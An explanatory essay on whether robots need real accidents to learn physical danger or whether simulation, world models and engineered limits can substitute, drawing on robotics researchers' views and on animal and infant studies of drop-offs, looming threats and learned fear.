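# Whether robots must really fail to learn physical danger, or whether simulation can stand in

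## The question and the main answers to it

A robot that moves around and handles objects has to learn to avoid accidents such as falling down stairs, breaking a glass or hitting a person. Some roboticists hold that it must learn this in the physical world, including by making mistakes there. Others think that accidents in a computer simulation, general knowledge of how the world works, or limits that engineers program in advance can be enough. The disagreement matters in practice because real accidents cost money and the worst cannot be undone.

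Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University, often gives the example of a driver on a road beside a cliff. He described it in *Yann LeCun*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, when he was also chief AI scientist at Meta. The driver knows without trying it that turning the wheel towards the edge will send the car over, because an everyday grasp of physics is enough to predict the result. A machine that learns by trial and error, without a model of the world, cannot predict this. LeCun reckoned that it would go over the cliff thousands of times before it learned that this is a bad idea, thousands more before it learned how to avoid it, and millions more before it could avoid it in every situation.

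LeCun did not take these figures from an experiment, but he gave a reason for their size. Such a learner only occasionally receives feedback, and that feedback is a single number rating an attempt as good or bad. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) estimates this at a few bits of information for some of the attempts, compared with millions of bits per sample for a system that learns by predicting hidden parts of an image or video. If a robot gets so little information from each fall, it needs a great many falls to learn.

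### The basic terms

Suppose a household robot has to carry a glass of water to a table. Its *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the robot senses into what it does. In *reinforcement learning*, the robot attempts the task repeatedly, a program scores each attempt with a number called the *reward*, and the training procedure adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. The designer might give 1 point if the glass arrives and 0 otherwise.

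At the start the policy is close to random, so the robot has to explore by taking actions whose results it does not know. Common exploration methods choose actions at random or treat untried actions as promising, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that neither does anything to avoid danger. Sergey Levine, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, said on the Imbue podcast in 2023 that a home robot running a plain reinforcement learning algorithm would probably wave its arm around, break the window, break all the dishes and then break itself.

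A *simulator* is a computer model of the robot, the glass and the rooms, in which the policy can practise without harming anything. A fall or breakage that happens only there is a *simulated failure*. Practice in a simulator can be repeated many times and run in parallel, which is also why reinforcement learning does so well at games, as Dawid and LeCun note. In the real world each action takes time, and a wrong one while driving can kill someone. The drawback of simulation is the *sim-to-real gap*, the difference between how a policy behaves in simulation and on the physical robot. If the simulated glass is a little less slippery than a wet one, a policy that never drops it in simulation may drop the real one. One common remedy is *domain randomization*, in which engineers train the policy across many simulators with varied friction, weight and lighting, so that the real kitchen resembles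 one more variation.

The robot also needs a *damage signal*, a measurement that indicates harm has occurred, as pain does in animals. The reward above cannot serve as one, because a broken glass scores 0, the same as a glass still standing on the counter. For the glass, the signal could be a sudden change of load at the robot's wrist or a button that a householder presses.

Designers can use a damage signal to subtract points, and they can also impose a *constraint*, a limit on harm or on permitted actions that the policy must respect however much reward it gives up. Suppose a breakage subtracts 10 points, and running instead of walking adds 0.2 points for speed but raises the chance of a breakage by one percentage point. The added expected loss is 0.1 points, less than the gain from speed, so a robot that maximises its reward will run. A constraint that caps its speed at walking pace would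 prevent it from running.

### Real failure and real experience

Arguments about robot learning often confuse real failure with real experience. A *real failure* is an event during physical operation that harms the robot, an object or a person, or would have done so without protection such as a safety harness. *Real experience* is any data from the physical robot, including data from runs in which nothing goes wrong. For example, a robot that safely carries a thousand full glasses gains real experience of their weight and of the jolt of a door sill without a real failure.

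Evidence that robots need real data does not yet show that they need accidents. In an early project at Google, Levine told Imbue, his team put 18 robot arms in a room and had them pick cheap plastic goods out of bins for months, making several hundred thousand attempts over roughly two years of robot time. A missed grasp harmed nothing, so the policy could learn from its misses on real hardware at almost no risk.

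Failures also differ in how easily they can be recovered from. A robot can pick up a dropped cloth and carry on. A dropped glass is lost, though the household recovers. An injured person may not recover, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* adds cases in which a bad choice destroys the robot or traps it in a state it cannot leave. Levine relies on this difference when he argues that household work is an easier place to start than driving. In *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, he told Dwarkesh Patel that parents will let a child wash dishes unsupervised, even though dishes break, but would not put a teenager alone in a car to learn. Someone who corrects a mistake at the sink finishes the task and learns how to avoid the mistake next time, but mistakes on the road are often too serious to correct and learn from in this way.

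A damage signal can miss a failure. In Automated's *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI* (2026), Levine described a robot that washed a plate, dropped it on the floor, picked it up and put it away. An impact sensor might register the drop, but the failure was putting a dirty plate among the clean ones, and to notice this the robot has to know that floors make plates dirty.

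### Four answers

*The world has to supply the information.* Levine set out this position most fully when Patel asked why robots could not learn in simulation as pilots and racing drivers do. He answered that a system can use experience it generates itself to rehearse and to compare the likely results of different actions. But it can't learn more about the world that way, because "information about the world needs to get injected into the system" from somewhere.

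The knowledge in a classical simulator comes from a person who knows the equations of motion and writes them as code. Levine thinks the most powerful source of synthetic experience is now probably a good learned model, which may hold finer detail than any engineer could write. But that model learned from experience of the world, so its knowledge still comes from real experience. He also finds the comparison with pilots misleading, because a pilot in a simulator knows that a real aircraft with several hundred passengers comes afterwards and practises with that in mind. A network trained on both simulated and real data has no such aim and learns the simulator as one more task, rather like somebody trying to get good at a flying game.

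Levine's argument is about information, and the accidents that supply it need not be the robot's own. A simulator in which glasses shatter on tiles contains what engineers know about glass, and people broke many glasses before any robot existed. The argument does rule out a robot discovering, by simulation alone, a hazard that was unknown to the simulator's builders and absent from its data. People disagree even about this version. Under an essay of his on the same theme, Levine remarked that quite a few readers had called it obvious, about half of them obviously right and the other half obviously wrong. One reader objected there that calling the real thing the best thing to train on is nearly a tautology, and that the useful question is how much of it a robot needs.

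*Simulated failure is enough.* A robot "cannot safely fall millions of times," as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it, but it can do so in a simulator. On this view, the policy needs to learn the link between an action and its consequence, and it can do that without anything actually breaking. Proponents often cite OpenAI's robot hand Dactyl, which learned to manipulate a Rubik's cube with domain randomization and without any policy learning on real data. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) makes a similar case for software agents, which could explore a high-fidelity copy of the internet without catastrophic consequences outside it. The position depends on the simulator reproducing the hazard closely enough, since a robot that practises with unbreakable glasses will learn nothing about shards.

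*Prediction from general knowledge is enough.* This answer follows LeCun's example of the driver beside the cliff. The machine needs a *world model*, a learned model that predicts what will follow from an action, so that it can reject a dangerous action before taking it. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes a teenager who has never driven on snow but knows that snow is slippery and that aggressive driving could end in a skid. In LeCun's proposed design, one module suggests sequences of actions, the world model predicts where each would lead, and another module scores how bad each predicted result would be. The machine then carries out the first step of the sequence with the least bad score.

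Failure still has a small role in this scheme. In *World Models*, LeCun (2026) advises researchers to use reinforcement learning only when a plan does not produce the predicted outcome, to correct the world model or the estimate of future costs. A mishap would then correct a machine that already avoids most dangers. For the source of that knowledge, LeCun points to babies, who he thinks learn how the world works mostly by watching, because they can hardly act in their first months. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives the answer some formal support by arguing that an agent must have learned a world model if it has to succeed without repeated attempts, perhaps because it could die.

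Planning makes some prediction errors worse. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that errors accumulate over a long imagined sequence, and that a search for the best action can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. For example, if the model places the edge of a cliff a metre too far out, the route the planner rates best may go over the real edge.

*Designed limits are enough.* On this view, the robot does not have to know the dangers because the engineers do. They cap its speed and grip force, keep it away from the stairs and make it stop when it touches a person. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* observes that real projects can often avoid the hazards of exploration by hard-coding the avoidance of catastrophic behaviour. It adds that this works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them ahead of time. A fenced factory cell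 may meet that condition. A family kitchen hardly does, since sooner or later someone will leave a glass on a hot stove or a toddler will crawl under the table.

### How researchers combine the answers

Few people hold only one of these positions. In his 2026 conversation with Automated, Levine called work with simulation and video "good things to do" and asked only that it build on models already trained on a lot of real data. He conceded to Imbue that later grasping systems, which combine deep learning with simulation and three-dimensional sensing, work better than his own, which used only real data. He also gives prediction a large role. He told Patel that common sense is the ability to make reasonable guesses about what might happen without experiencing the mistake first, and he thinks language and vision models supply some of it. For example, such a model can predict what is likely to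 happen to somebody who walks past a slippery-floor sign.

LeCun builds some limits into his machine. Meta AI describes a fixed part of the cost module, which training cannot change, that computes immediate discomfort from such things as damage to the machine and violations of hard-coded constraints. Like Levine, he also values real-world data. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 110 trillion bytes through the eyes, compared with the 90 trillion bytes of text used to train a typical large language model. They differ mainly over which data matters most. LeCun expects a machine to learn largely by observing and less often by acting, while Levine wants data from robots at work and considers it useful to include occasional failures that a robot can then resolve.

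In 2021 the roboticist Eric Jang explained why he had changed his mind about simulation. Three years earlier he had opposed it, partly because soft toys and jointed tools are hard to model and the real world is disordered without anyone having to model it. He also disliked methods that rely on millions of trials, and remarked that a human does not need a fatal accident to learn to drive. He then spent three years on a successful project that used mainly real robots.

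This success persuaded Jang that much of the testing had to move into software, preferably into simulators built from real data. A robot that can do hundreds of tasks in any kitchen needs testing on hundreds of tasks in many kitchens. If it succeeds about half the time, measuring its success rate to within about 1.4 percentage points either way takes some 5,000 trials, and experiments on real robots rarely come near that number. Each small improvement would require another round of trials. Jang's reasons had more to do with measuring robots than with teaching them about danger, but accidents are even harder to measure, because a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs will probably not appear in a test of 5,000.

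Several fields offer evidence on how far each answer is true. Biologists and psychologists have studied how animals and infants come to avoid drops and other dangers, and what the experience of falling adds. Theorists have proved results about what a learner can and cannot find out without failing. Roboticists have trained machines on simulated falls and breakages, on real crashes, and under penalties and constraints. Other researchers have tested what models learn about danger from text and video. Companies and regulators hold records of what machines in service have done.

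## Animal experiments on danger avoided without injury

Some animals avoid a dangerous drop the first time they see one, before a fall could have taught them to. The best-known evidence comes from the visual cliff, an apparatus that the psychologists Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk developed at Cornell University in the 1950s. The animal sees a sheer drop, but a sheet of glass over it prevents a fall, so experimenters can safely test whether the animal will go over the edge.

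### The visual cliff

Gibson and Walk began with rats that they had raised in the dark for another experiment. Rodkey, in *A brief history of Eleanor Gibson's visual cliff research*, explains that raising the rats had taken a lot of work, and the two wanted a second result from them. Karl Lashley had reported in 1934 that dark-reared rats, in the words of Adolph (2000), "match the force of their jumps to the size of a drop-off". But Lashley had to train his rats in the light before testing their jumps, so they might have learned to judge distance during the training, which the visual cliff did not require.

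The first version was a sheet of glass with checked wallpaper 3 inches below it on one side and 53 inches below it on the other. A board 3 inches high separated the two sides. The researchers put each rat on the board, watched it for five minutes and noted where it stepped down. Rats raised in the dark chose the shallow side as consistently as rats raised in the light, though the researchers had expected them to step onto either side.

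A draught or a smell might have kept the rats off the deep side, so the researchers put wallpaper directly under the glass there too. The rats then explored both sides and often crossed between them, so they had probably avoided the deep side earlier because they could see the depth.

Accounts of the rats differ. Simply Psychology's *Visual Cliff Experiment (Gibson & Walk, 1960)* says that rats showed little preference for the shallow side because they find their way by touch with their whiskers. The board probably explains the difference. According to Rodkey, rats on a flat sheet of glass seemed to pay too little attention to what lay beneath it, so Gibson and Walk added the board to make them look.

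Newborn animals give clearer evidence, since they have had almost no time to fall. Chicks less than a day old completely avoided the deep side, as did newborn goats and lambs. When Gibson placed the goats and lambs on the deep side, they froze or refused to put their feet down. With an adjustable floor, she found that goats froze once the wallpaper was more than a foot below the glass. They never became comfortable there, even though the glass held them every time.

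So the goats avoided the drop without needing any experience, and they kept avoiding it even after harmless experience. Similarly, if an engineer programs a robot to halt at any visible drop of more than a foot, it will also halt at a glass floor over such a drop, however often the floor has held.

A summary line in Scientific American's *The "Visual Cliff"* (1960) said that all species tested seemed to avoid a sharp drop as soon as they could move about. Later research has narrowed this claim. Adolph contrasts animals that walk soon after birth, such as goats, with those born helpless, which need a long period of moving around before they avoid a drop. Simply Psychology reports that kittens kept in the dark until they were 27 days old showed no preference between the shallow and deep sides, but matched other kittens after about a week in the light. Human infants also need experience of moving,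 although *The role of locomotion in psychological development* (Anderson, Campos and colleagues, 2013) rules out falls as the main cause of their wariness.

### Kittens that moved and kittens that rode

In *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior* (1963), Richard Held and Alan Hein studied what kittens gain from their time in the light. They raised ten pairs of kittens in the dark, apart from three hours a day in a striped, drum-shaped enclosure. One kitten of each pair wore a harness and walked around a central post. A linkage copied its movements to a small gondola carrying the other kitten, so both saw the stripes move past in much the same way. Both could walk in their dark cages between sessions, so the rider did not lack exercise.

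On the visual cliff, the kittens that had walked always stepped down on the shallow side. The kittens that had ridden chose each side about equally often. After two days of free movement in a lit room, the riders also avoided the deep side.

The enclosure had a level floor, so the walking kittens could not have learned about drops by falling off anything in it. They could learn how the view changes when they take a step, and this real experience was apparently all they needed to recognise a drop later.

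The result also counts against relying as heavily on observation as LeCun does, because the riders had watched as much as their partners but could not use what they saw. A robot trained only on video may have a similar problem, because video does not show how the view depends on the robot's own commands. Walk was not convinced that movement mattered in its own right. Anderson and colleagues quote his view that movement's function "seems to be mainly that of properly directing attention." If he was right, a learner that looked at the right things could do without some of the movement.

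### Looming shadows

Because a mouse caught by a hawk cannot learn from the attack, *Rapid Innate Defensive Responses of Mice to Looming Visual Stimuli* (Yilmaz and Meister, 2013) tested whether mice respond to a simulated attack without having experienced a real one. Each mouse was placed in a box with a screen for a ceiling and a small shelter in one corner. After ten minutes, a black disc appeared overhead and grew from 2 to 20 degrees of the mouse's field of view in a quarter of a second, as an approaching bird might. The display repeated 15 times.

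Most of the ten mice in the main test ran for the shelter, and the rest froze. Three of the runners set off before the disc had reached full size. The mice responded at the first exposure, and the quickest reacted faster than other researchers had reported for mice given a painful foot shock.

Yilmaz and Meister tested whether mice were simply frightened by something new by showing similar displays to other mice. A disc shown from below the floor caused no escapes. No mouse fled within a second when shown a white disc that grew, a white disc that shrank or a disc that darkened without growing. Mice fled within a second when the black disc expanded at 35 degrees per second, but not when it expanded ten times faster or ten times slower. The researchers always showed the growing black disc last when they compared it with other discs, so getting used to the displays would have weakened the mice's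 response to it.

The mice were 8 to 12 weeks old and had grown up with normal light, so earlier experience could still have played some part. For instance, laboratory staff pick mice up from above, and a descending hand is also a large object that quickly grows in the mouse's view. Mice at Harvard fled every time, while some at the California Institute of Technology froze, and Yilmaz and Meister suspected that conditions in the two animal facilities caused the difference. *Divergent midbrain circuits orchestrate escape and freezing responses to looming stimuli* describes the same mixture in 58 male mice new to the display, some of which ran and then froze while others froze at once.

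Narushima, Agetsuma and Nabekura (2022), in *Development and experience-dependent modulation of the defensive behaviors of mice*, measured how the response develops. At 16 days old, soon after their eyes open, 11 of 12 mice never escaped from the disc. Mice escaped in about 18% of trials at three weeks, 66% at four weeks, and around half at later ages. None of these mice had seen the disc before their test.

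The same researchers then kept 30 mice in the dark for the week in which escape normally becomes common. These mice escaped from the looming disc in 22% of trials, compared with 54% for 12 mice kept in identical boxes with the lights on, and they froze in 30% of trials instead of 8%. They could still run just as fast and find the shelter, but their response to the disc had changed. Dark-reared mice that had seen the disc in one test escaped more often in a second test a week later, although the disc had never hurt them. Mice seem to be born with the basis of the response, and ordinary light and harmless encounters then affect whether they run or freeze.

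### Fear learned by watching

Monkeys can learn to fear something by watching another monkey's reaction to it. The psychologists Susan Mineka and Michael Cook studied this in rhesus monkeys. They let young laboratory-reared monkeys that did not fear snakes watch their snake-fearing parents react to real, toy and model snakes. No snake touched the young monkeys, but *Generalization of socially transmitted and instructed avoidance* reports that five of the six readily came to fear and avoid snakes, including in new surroundings.

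A live demonstration does not show exactly what the observer learned from. In *Selective Associations in the Observational Conditioning of Fear in Rhesus Monkeys* (1990), Cook and Mineka used edited video instead. One group of monkeys saw a frightened monkey that appeared to be reacting to a toy snake, and a calm monkey beside artificial flowers. For the other group, the researchers switched the objects, so the frightened monkey appeared to be reacting to the flowers. The first group learned to fear snakes, but the second learned to fear neither flowers nor snakes.

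Cook and Mineka tested whether the flowers were harder to see or remember on a screen by training other monkeys to use the same video images as cues for food. These monkeys learned equally well with snakes and with flowers, so the difference was specific to fear. The earlier monkeys had learned a danger by watching only when they were already disposed to learn it.

*How observing others influences the subsequent acquisition of fear of bodily sensations* reports that monkeys that first watched another monkey behave calmly with snakes acquired less fear, or none, when they later watched a frightened one. Uneventful direct experience can have a similar effect. *Inhibition of Vicariously Learned Fear in Children Using Positive Modeling* gives the example of a child who has met many friendly dogs and is then less likely to become afraid after one bad encounter. A long record of safe runs could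 similarly make a robot slow to respond to the first sign that something has changed.

Some monkeys may fear snakes without a demonstration. *Lesions of either anterior orbitofrontal cortex or ventrolateral prefrontal cortex*, which reports experiments on marmosets, cites several studies in which captive-bred monkeys feared snakes without having met one. This is compatible with Mineka and Cook's findings, because they picked observers that had no such fear. Their experiments show that monkeys can acquire the fear by watching others, but not how many need to watch others to acquire it.

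### Learning from one bad meal

Rats learn about poison from real harm, but they need very little of it. In 1955 John Garcia and colleagues let rats drink sweetened water while exposing them to radiation that made them ill. After a single session, the rats avoided the sweet taste for weeks. Later experiments showed that rats could connect a taste with an illness that began an hour or more later.

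Garcia and Robert Koelling found in *Relation of Cue to Consequence in Avoidance Learning* (1966) that this quick learning works only for certain pairings. Their rats drank flavoured water from a spout that set off a flash and a click at every lick. The researchers made some rats ill and gave others electric shocks, then tested the flavour separately from the flash and click. The rats that had been ill avoided the flavour but drank the water that came with the flash and click. The shocked rats did the opposite.

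Both groups had the same cues available, so the rats must have been more ready to connect some causes with some effects. This readiness makes each failure far more useful. Suppose a thousand things happened before a rat fell ill, all equally likely causes. Picking out the right one would take about ten yes-or-no answers, since ten can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. But if the rat considers only unfamiliar tastes and has met just one that day, a single illness is enough to identify the cause. LeCun's imagined driver has no such restrictions, which is partly why it needs thousands of crashes.

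The restriction also has a drawback. For the shocked rats, the taste predicted the shock as well as the flash did, but they failed to learn this. Engineers who build similar restrictions into a robot will speed up its learning about the dangers they anticipated, but may slow or prevent its learning about others.

People seem to have such biases too. *Venomous snakes elicit stronger fear than nonvenomous ones* reviews research in which experimenters paired pictures with electric shocks, and volunteers developed stronger physical responses to snakes and spiders than to flowers and mushrooms.

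### People who feel no pain

A few people are born unable to feel pain, and their lives show the limits of avoiding danger without a signal that the body is being damaged. In *An SCN9A Channelopathy Causes Congenital Inability to Experience Pain* (2006), James Cox and colleagues studied six affected children from three families in northern Pakistan and traced the condition to mutations in a gene that pain-sensing nerve cells need to send signals. The children had normal intelligence and could feel touch, warmth and pressure.

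All six had bitten and injured their lips or tongue in early childhood, and two had lost the front third of the tongue. They often had cuts and bruises. Doctors found some broken bones and bone infections only after somebody noticed a limp or a limb that the child was not using. The researchers had first heard of the condition through a boy who performed in the street by putting knives through his arms and walking on burning coals. He died before his fourteenth birthday after jumping off a house roof.

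These children could see a drop and hear a warning as well as other children, but they lacked a signal that small harm was happening, and small harm can accumulate into serious injury. So an animal may not need to go over a cliff to avoid cliffs, but it seems to need some way of detecting damage while there is still time to stop. Without an artificial damage signal, a robot might likewise keep lifting with an overheating motor until the motor fails.

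Six children from three families are a small group. Pain makes a person pull away and rest an injured limb, and it teaches them to avoid the cause next time. The children lacked all of these effects, so their cases cannot show how much of the harm came from poor learning.

Information about damage may not be enough by itself. In *Pain: The Gift Nobody Wants* (1993, with Philip Yancey), the surgeon Paul Brand describes fitting pressure alarms to some of his leprosy patients, who had numb hands and feet. He reports that they ignored the alarms or switched them off when they wanted to finish a job.

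### Whether evolution did the failing

Newborn goats' caution may still depend on real failures by earlier animals. Gibson and Walk argued, in a passage that Nautilus quotes, that a species can survive only if its members can judge depth by the time they move around independently. If so, goats that walked off ledges left fewer descendants, and newborn goats are cautious partly because of those deaths.

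In *A Critique of Pure Learning and What Artificial Neural Networks Can Learn from Animal Brains* (2019), Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, argues more generally that most animal behaviour comes largely from brain wiring specified by the genome, rather than from clever learning during life. Evolution shaped that genome over many generations. Training an artificial network from random settings therefore has to produce what animals inherit through evolution as well as what they learn, so comparing such a network with a newborn animal is misleading.

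Zador also explains why the genome can't store a finished brain. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons and at least 100 trillion connections. Naming the target of one connection takes about 37 bits, so a full wiring list would need some 3.7 million billion bits. The genome has about 3 billion letters at 2 bits each, or 6 billion bits, roughly 600,000 times too few. It can therefore hold only compact rules for building a brain, and Zador suggests that this limit may favour rules that work in many situations. One such rule would be to respond to any dark shape that grows quickly overhead.

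A day-old chick avoids a drop without having fallen, but this does not show that an untrained robot could. The robot's designers have to supply what the chick inherited, whether as code, a simulator or a network already trained on other data. Levine's claim that information about the world has to come from somewhere also holds for the chick, which got it by inheritance.

But the argument does not show that the robot's knowledge has to come from accidents. Natural selection could act on a tendency only through what happened to the animals that had it. Engineers can calculate the speed of a fall from the equations of motion and test a spare joint on a bench to find out what breaks it. They will still need real measurements, and perhaps some deliberate breakage, but they do not have to select cautious designs by letting complete robots fall down stairs.

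Natural selection also extracts little information from each death. A chick that dies walking off a ledge passes on none of its genes, good or bad, and there is no record of which ones contributed to the fall. A chick that narrowly escapes cannot genetically pass on what it learned. Engineers, by contrast, can examine the log of a single crash, find the cause and send a correction to every robot of the same model. Machines may therefore need far fewer real failures than evolution did, provided that somebody investigates each one.

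Animals do have an advantage over robots trained in simulation, because their inherited caution has survived a very large number of encounters with real ledges and hawks. However, evolution prepares animals mainly for dangers that recurred over many generations. A mouse runs from a growing shadow but has no comparable inherited response to a car. Most of what a household robot has to avoid is also recent, such as hot stoves, glass doors and electrical cables.

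### What the experiments cannot settle

All these experiments must keep their subjects reasonably safe, so they measure reactions to an apparent danger but not what would have happened if the danger had been real. A goat that refuses the deep side on every trial may still fall from a real hillside, and a few minutes of testing on glass is too little to estimate how often. The groups are also small, so the experiments would probably miss a rare lapse.

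The experimenters also cannot rule out every earlier mishap. Rats kept in a dark cage for three months will have stumbled and bumped into things, and may have learned something about edges by touch. This objection hardly applies to chicks less than a day old, so they are stronger evidence than the rats, even though the rat experiment had the more careful control.

Most of the tests also measure only whether an animal stays away from a danger. A household robot often has to work close to one, for example when carrying laundry down a staircase or lifting a pan off a lit stove. If it refused to approach the stairs, it would avoid a fall but could not carry the laundry down. The experiments with cliffs and shadows provide little evidence about how an animal learns to do such work safely.

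## Infant studies on what falling teaches

Infants fall very often, but according to Anderson and colleagues, several researchers have found only a weak link, or none, between how much infants have fallen and how soon they keep away from edges. We would expect a clear link if falling teaches people to avoid danger. An infant's experience of moving around independently better predicts how cautious the infant will be.

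### How infants become wary of heights

Mothers notice that infants who have just begun to crawl will go over the edge of a bed or a staircase unless somebody stops them. Within two to four weeks, infants avoid such drops.

Infants can see depth well before this. In one experiment that Anderson and colleagues describe, a researcher took six-month-olds who could not yet crawl and lowered them towards the visual cliff, the glass-covered drop that Gibson and Walk developed. The infants stretched out their arms to land only on the shallow side, so they could tell the two sides apart, but they still landed quite happily on the deep side.

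Older infants have usually crawled for longer, which makes it hard to separate the effect of crawling from that of age. Researchers therefore took infants who could not yet crawl and gave a randomly chosen group practice in a small powered cart, which moved forward when the infant pulled a joystick. They then lowered all the infants, including those who had no cart, onto both sides of the visual cliff and measured their heart rates. The infants who had driven the cart showed a larger difference in heart rate between the deep and shallow sides.

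An infant sitting in a cart does not topple over after a wrong turn. Because the drivers were chosen at random, they probably fell no more often at home than the other infants. This is good evidence that infants can become wary of heights through real experience without failing. However, the experiment measured only a bodily reaction, because infants who cannot crawl have no way to refuse to cross.

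The psychologists Bennett Bertenthal and Joseph Campos proposed an explanation based on balance. As an infant crawls forward, its surroundings stream past at the edges of its view, and it learns to use this motion to stay steady. Adults feel the same effect when a neighbouring train pulls out and their own seems to move. At the edge of a drop, the nearest visible surface is far away and hardly appears to move, so the infant loses this information and feels unsteady.

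To test this, researchers sat infants in a small room with sliding side walls and measured how much the infants swayed when the walls moved. Infants who had driven the cart swayed more, and only those who swayed more were warier on the visual cliff. In another experiment, the researchers put patterned walls along the deep side, which restored some of the missing motion. Early results suggested that experienced crawlers were then more willing to cross.

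A robot could use a similar cue. If its cameras stop giving a reliable estimate of its own movement at the top of a staircase, it can slow down even if it has never fallen down one.

### Tests at the edge of a real drop

Glass makes the visual cliff safe, but it can hide mistakes. Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph (2016), in *Decisions at the Brink*, discuss a well-known experiment in which no infant crossed the glass to a mother who looked frightened, but 11 of the 17 went past the edge before turning back. Without the glass, those 11 would have fallen.

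Karasik and colleagues used a real drop instead. An infant starts on a fixed platform beside a second platform on a hydraulic lift, which an assistant can lower by up to 90 cm, more than the infant's height. An experimenter moves alongside and catches any infant who falls.

The researchers first found the largest drop each infant could manage. They started at 1 cm, added 3 cm after each success, and subtracted 2 cm after two failures (falls or refusals). They stopped when they found a drop that the infant managed at least two times out of three, while failing at least two times out of three at drops 1, 2 and 3 cm larger. This took about 44 trials per infant. The limits ranged from 1 cm to 28 cm, so the same drop could be easy for one infant and impossible for another.

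The researchers then tested 30 infants at drops that included one 6 cm beyond each infant's limit and one of 90 cm. Eleven were 12-month-olds who had been crawling for about four months, ten were 12-month-olds who had been walking for about six weeks, and nine were 18-month-olds who had been walking for more than five months.

The experienced crawlers and walkers rarely tried to crawl or walk over either of these drops, but the new walkers often did. When their mothers encouraged them, the new walkers tried to walk over the drop just beyond their limit on 55% of trials and over the 90 cm drop on 45%. Six of the ten stepped off the 90 cm drop at least once. Yet the new walkers were the same age as the crawlers and had spent a similar time crawling before they walked.

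The new walkers had probably fallen several times while the researchers were finding their limits, but many stepped off again. An adult caught them each time, so this shows only that harmless falls taught them little in a session of about 90 minutes. A painful fall might have taught them more. They may also have learned to expect a rescue, although the experienced infants had the same protection and still refused to step off. Infants followed over time in earlier tests became more cautious, even though someone always caught them.

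Each mother encouraged her infant on some trials and discouraged the infant on others, whatever the size of the drop. The 18-month-olds followed this advice only at the limit of their ability, where they could not be sure of succeeding. The experienced crawlers also followed it on somewhat smaller drops, but ignored encouragement to crawl over dangerous ones. All three groups hesitated almost twice as long when their mothers discouraged them, so even the new walkers noticed the warning.

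But the new walkers, who were the most likely to fall, benefited only a little from being warned. Discouragement reduced their attempts at the 90 cm drop from 45% to 30% of trials, and made no reliable difference at the drop just beyond their limit. The other infants seemed to combine advice with a rough idea of what they could do, which the new walkers did not yet have.

### Whether caution carries over from crawling to walking

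Karen Adolph, a psychologist at New York University, argues that infants have to learn about drops again in each new posture. For *Specificity of Learning*, she tested nine-month-olds who were used to sitting but had less experience crawling. In *Babies posture to learn*, Bower describes an infant who crawls towards a ball on another platform, reaches a gap more than two feet deep and keeps going until an adult catches him. When the adult seats him at the edge with his legs dangling, he stays put and looks at the ball. When he gets another chance to crawl, he goes over the edge again.

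The infant sees the same gap each time, so poor eyesight cannot explain the difference. According to Adolph, he has learned how far he can lean without losing his balance while sitting, but not yet while crawling. Similarly, some infants who had recently started to walk avoided a steep slope when crawling, then tried to walk down it on the next trial.

*Cliff or Step?* (Kretch and Adolph, 2012) reports the same pattern at an adjustable drop. None of the experienced crawlers tried to crawl over a 90 cm drop, while 63% of the new walkers stepped off it.

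Other researchers have found that crawlers' caution does carry over. In *The Effect of Specific Locomotor Experiences on Infants’ Avoidance Behaviour*, Burnay, Cordovil and colleagues (2020) tested 58 crawlers and 44 walkers at a real drop of 75 cm. Each infant wore a harness with a loose rope that stopped a fall within 5 cm, so no adult had to stand ready to catch them. About a third of each group fell. For crawlers, each extra month of moving independently nearly doubled the odds of avoiding the fall.

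The walkers who fell and those who did not had both been walking for 1.86 months on average. If walkers had to start learning again, those with more walking experience should have avoided the drop more often. Those who avoided it tended to be older and to have crawled for longer. Burnay and colleagues conclude that infants keep what they learned while crawling and only have to adjust it to walking. Their evidence that crawling experience helps is weaker than their evidence that walking experience does not, because after they adjusted for age, the data were also compatible with crawling having no effect.

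Testing the same infants over time can provide a better comparison than testing different groups. In *Experienced crawlers avoid real and water drop-offs, even when they are walking*, Burnay reports on 25 infants tested as experienced crawlers, after about three weeks of walking, and again after about five months. They avoided the drop as crawlers and behaved no differently as new walkers.

Differences in method may explain part of the conflict. Kretch and Adolph gave each infant many trials and varied the height from trial to trial, so a new walker had several chances to step off. Burnay and colleagues gave each infant one trial, as in a first encounter with a dangerous place. An adult standing close by may also have made infants bolder than a harness did. Neither side has shown that these differences explain the whole conflict.

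Even if some caution carries over, a new way of moving can make old judgements wrong. In a press release from the Society for Research in Child Development (SRCD), Adolph advised people designing safety measures for infants to pay special attention to newly emerging skills. Engineers should likewise be careful after giving a robot longer legs or a heavier arm, even if the old version had an excellent safety record.

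### Drops into water and slopes into water

Burnay and colleagues also tested the 102 infants at the edge of a tub of water that was level with their platform. They found no significant difference between the number who fell into the water and the number who fell from the dry drop. Infants with more experience of moving independently avoided both more often. These infants probably recognised that the water would not hold them up, and did not need a near-drowning to learn this.

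Infants were much worse at avoiding water on a gentle slope than at an edge. *Infant Drowning Prevention* (Burnay, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) compares the water's edge with a 10-degree ramp leading into water 75 cm deep. At the edge, 30% of infants fell in, but 62% of the 77 infants on the ramp went in until the water touched their chins. More experience of crawling or walking did not make infants on the ramp more cautious.

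The ramp supports the infant at every step, so experience with solid ground does not help the infant notice that the water is getting too deep. The researchers tested infants in Portugal at the edge and infants in New Zealand on the ramp, which weakens the comparison. But if the difference is real, learning to move safely does not teach infants about dangers that don't affect their footing. A robot that has learned to recognise unstable ground could likewise walk into a puddle that ruins its electronics.

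### Fear or knowledge of one's own abilities

Researchers also disagree about why experienced infants avoid drops. Anderson and colleagues argue that these infants become wary of heights themselves. Once infants have moved around on their own, their hearts speed up when an adult lowers them onto the deep side of the visual cliff. Some also look distressed or stiffen when an adult pushes them towards it.

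Adolph argues that an infant who feared heights, or connected them with falling, would avoid a drop in every posture. She thinks infants learn to perceive which actions their bodies can manage. Psychologists call the actions that a place allows a particular body *affordances*. Walking down a 20 cm drop is an affordance for an adult, but not for an infant who can manage drops of only 5 cm.

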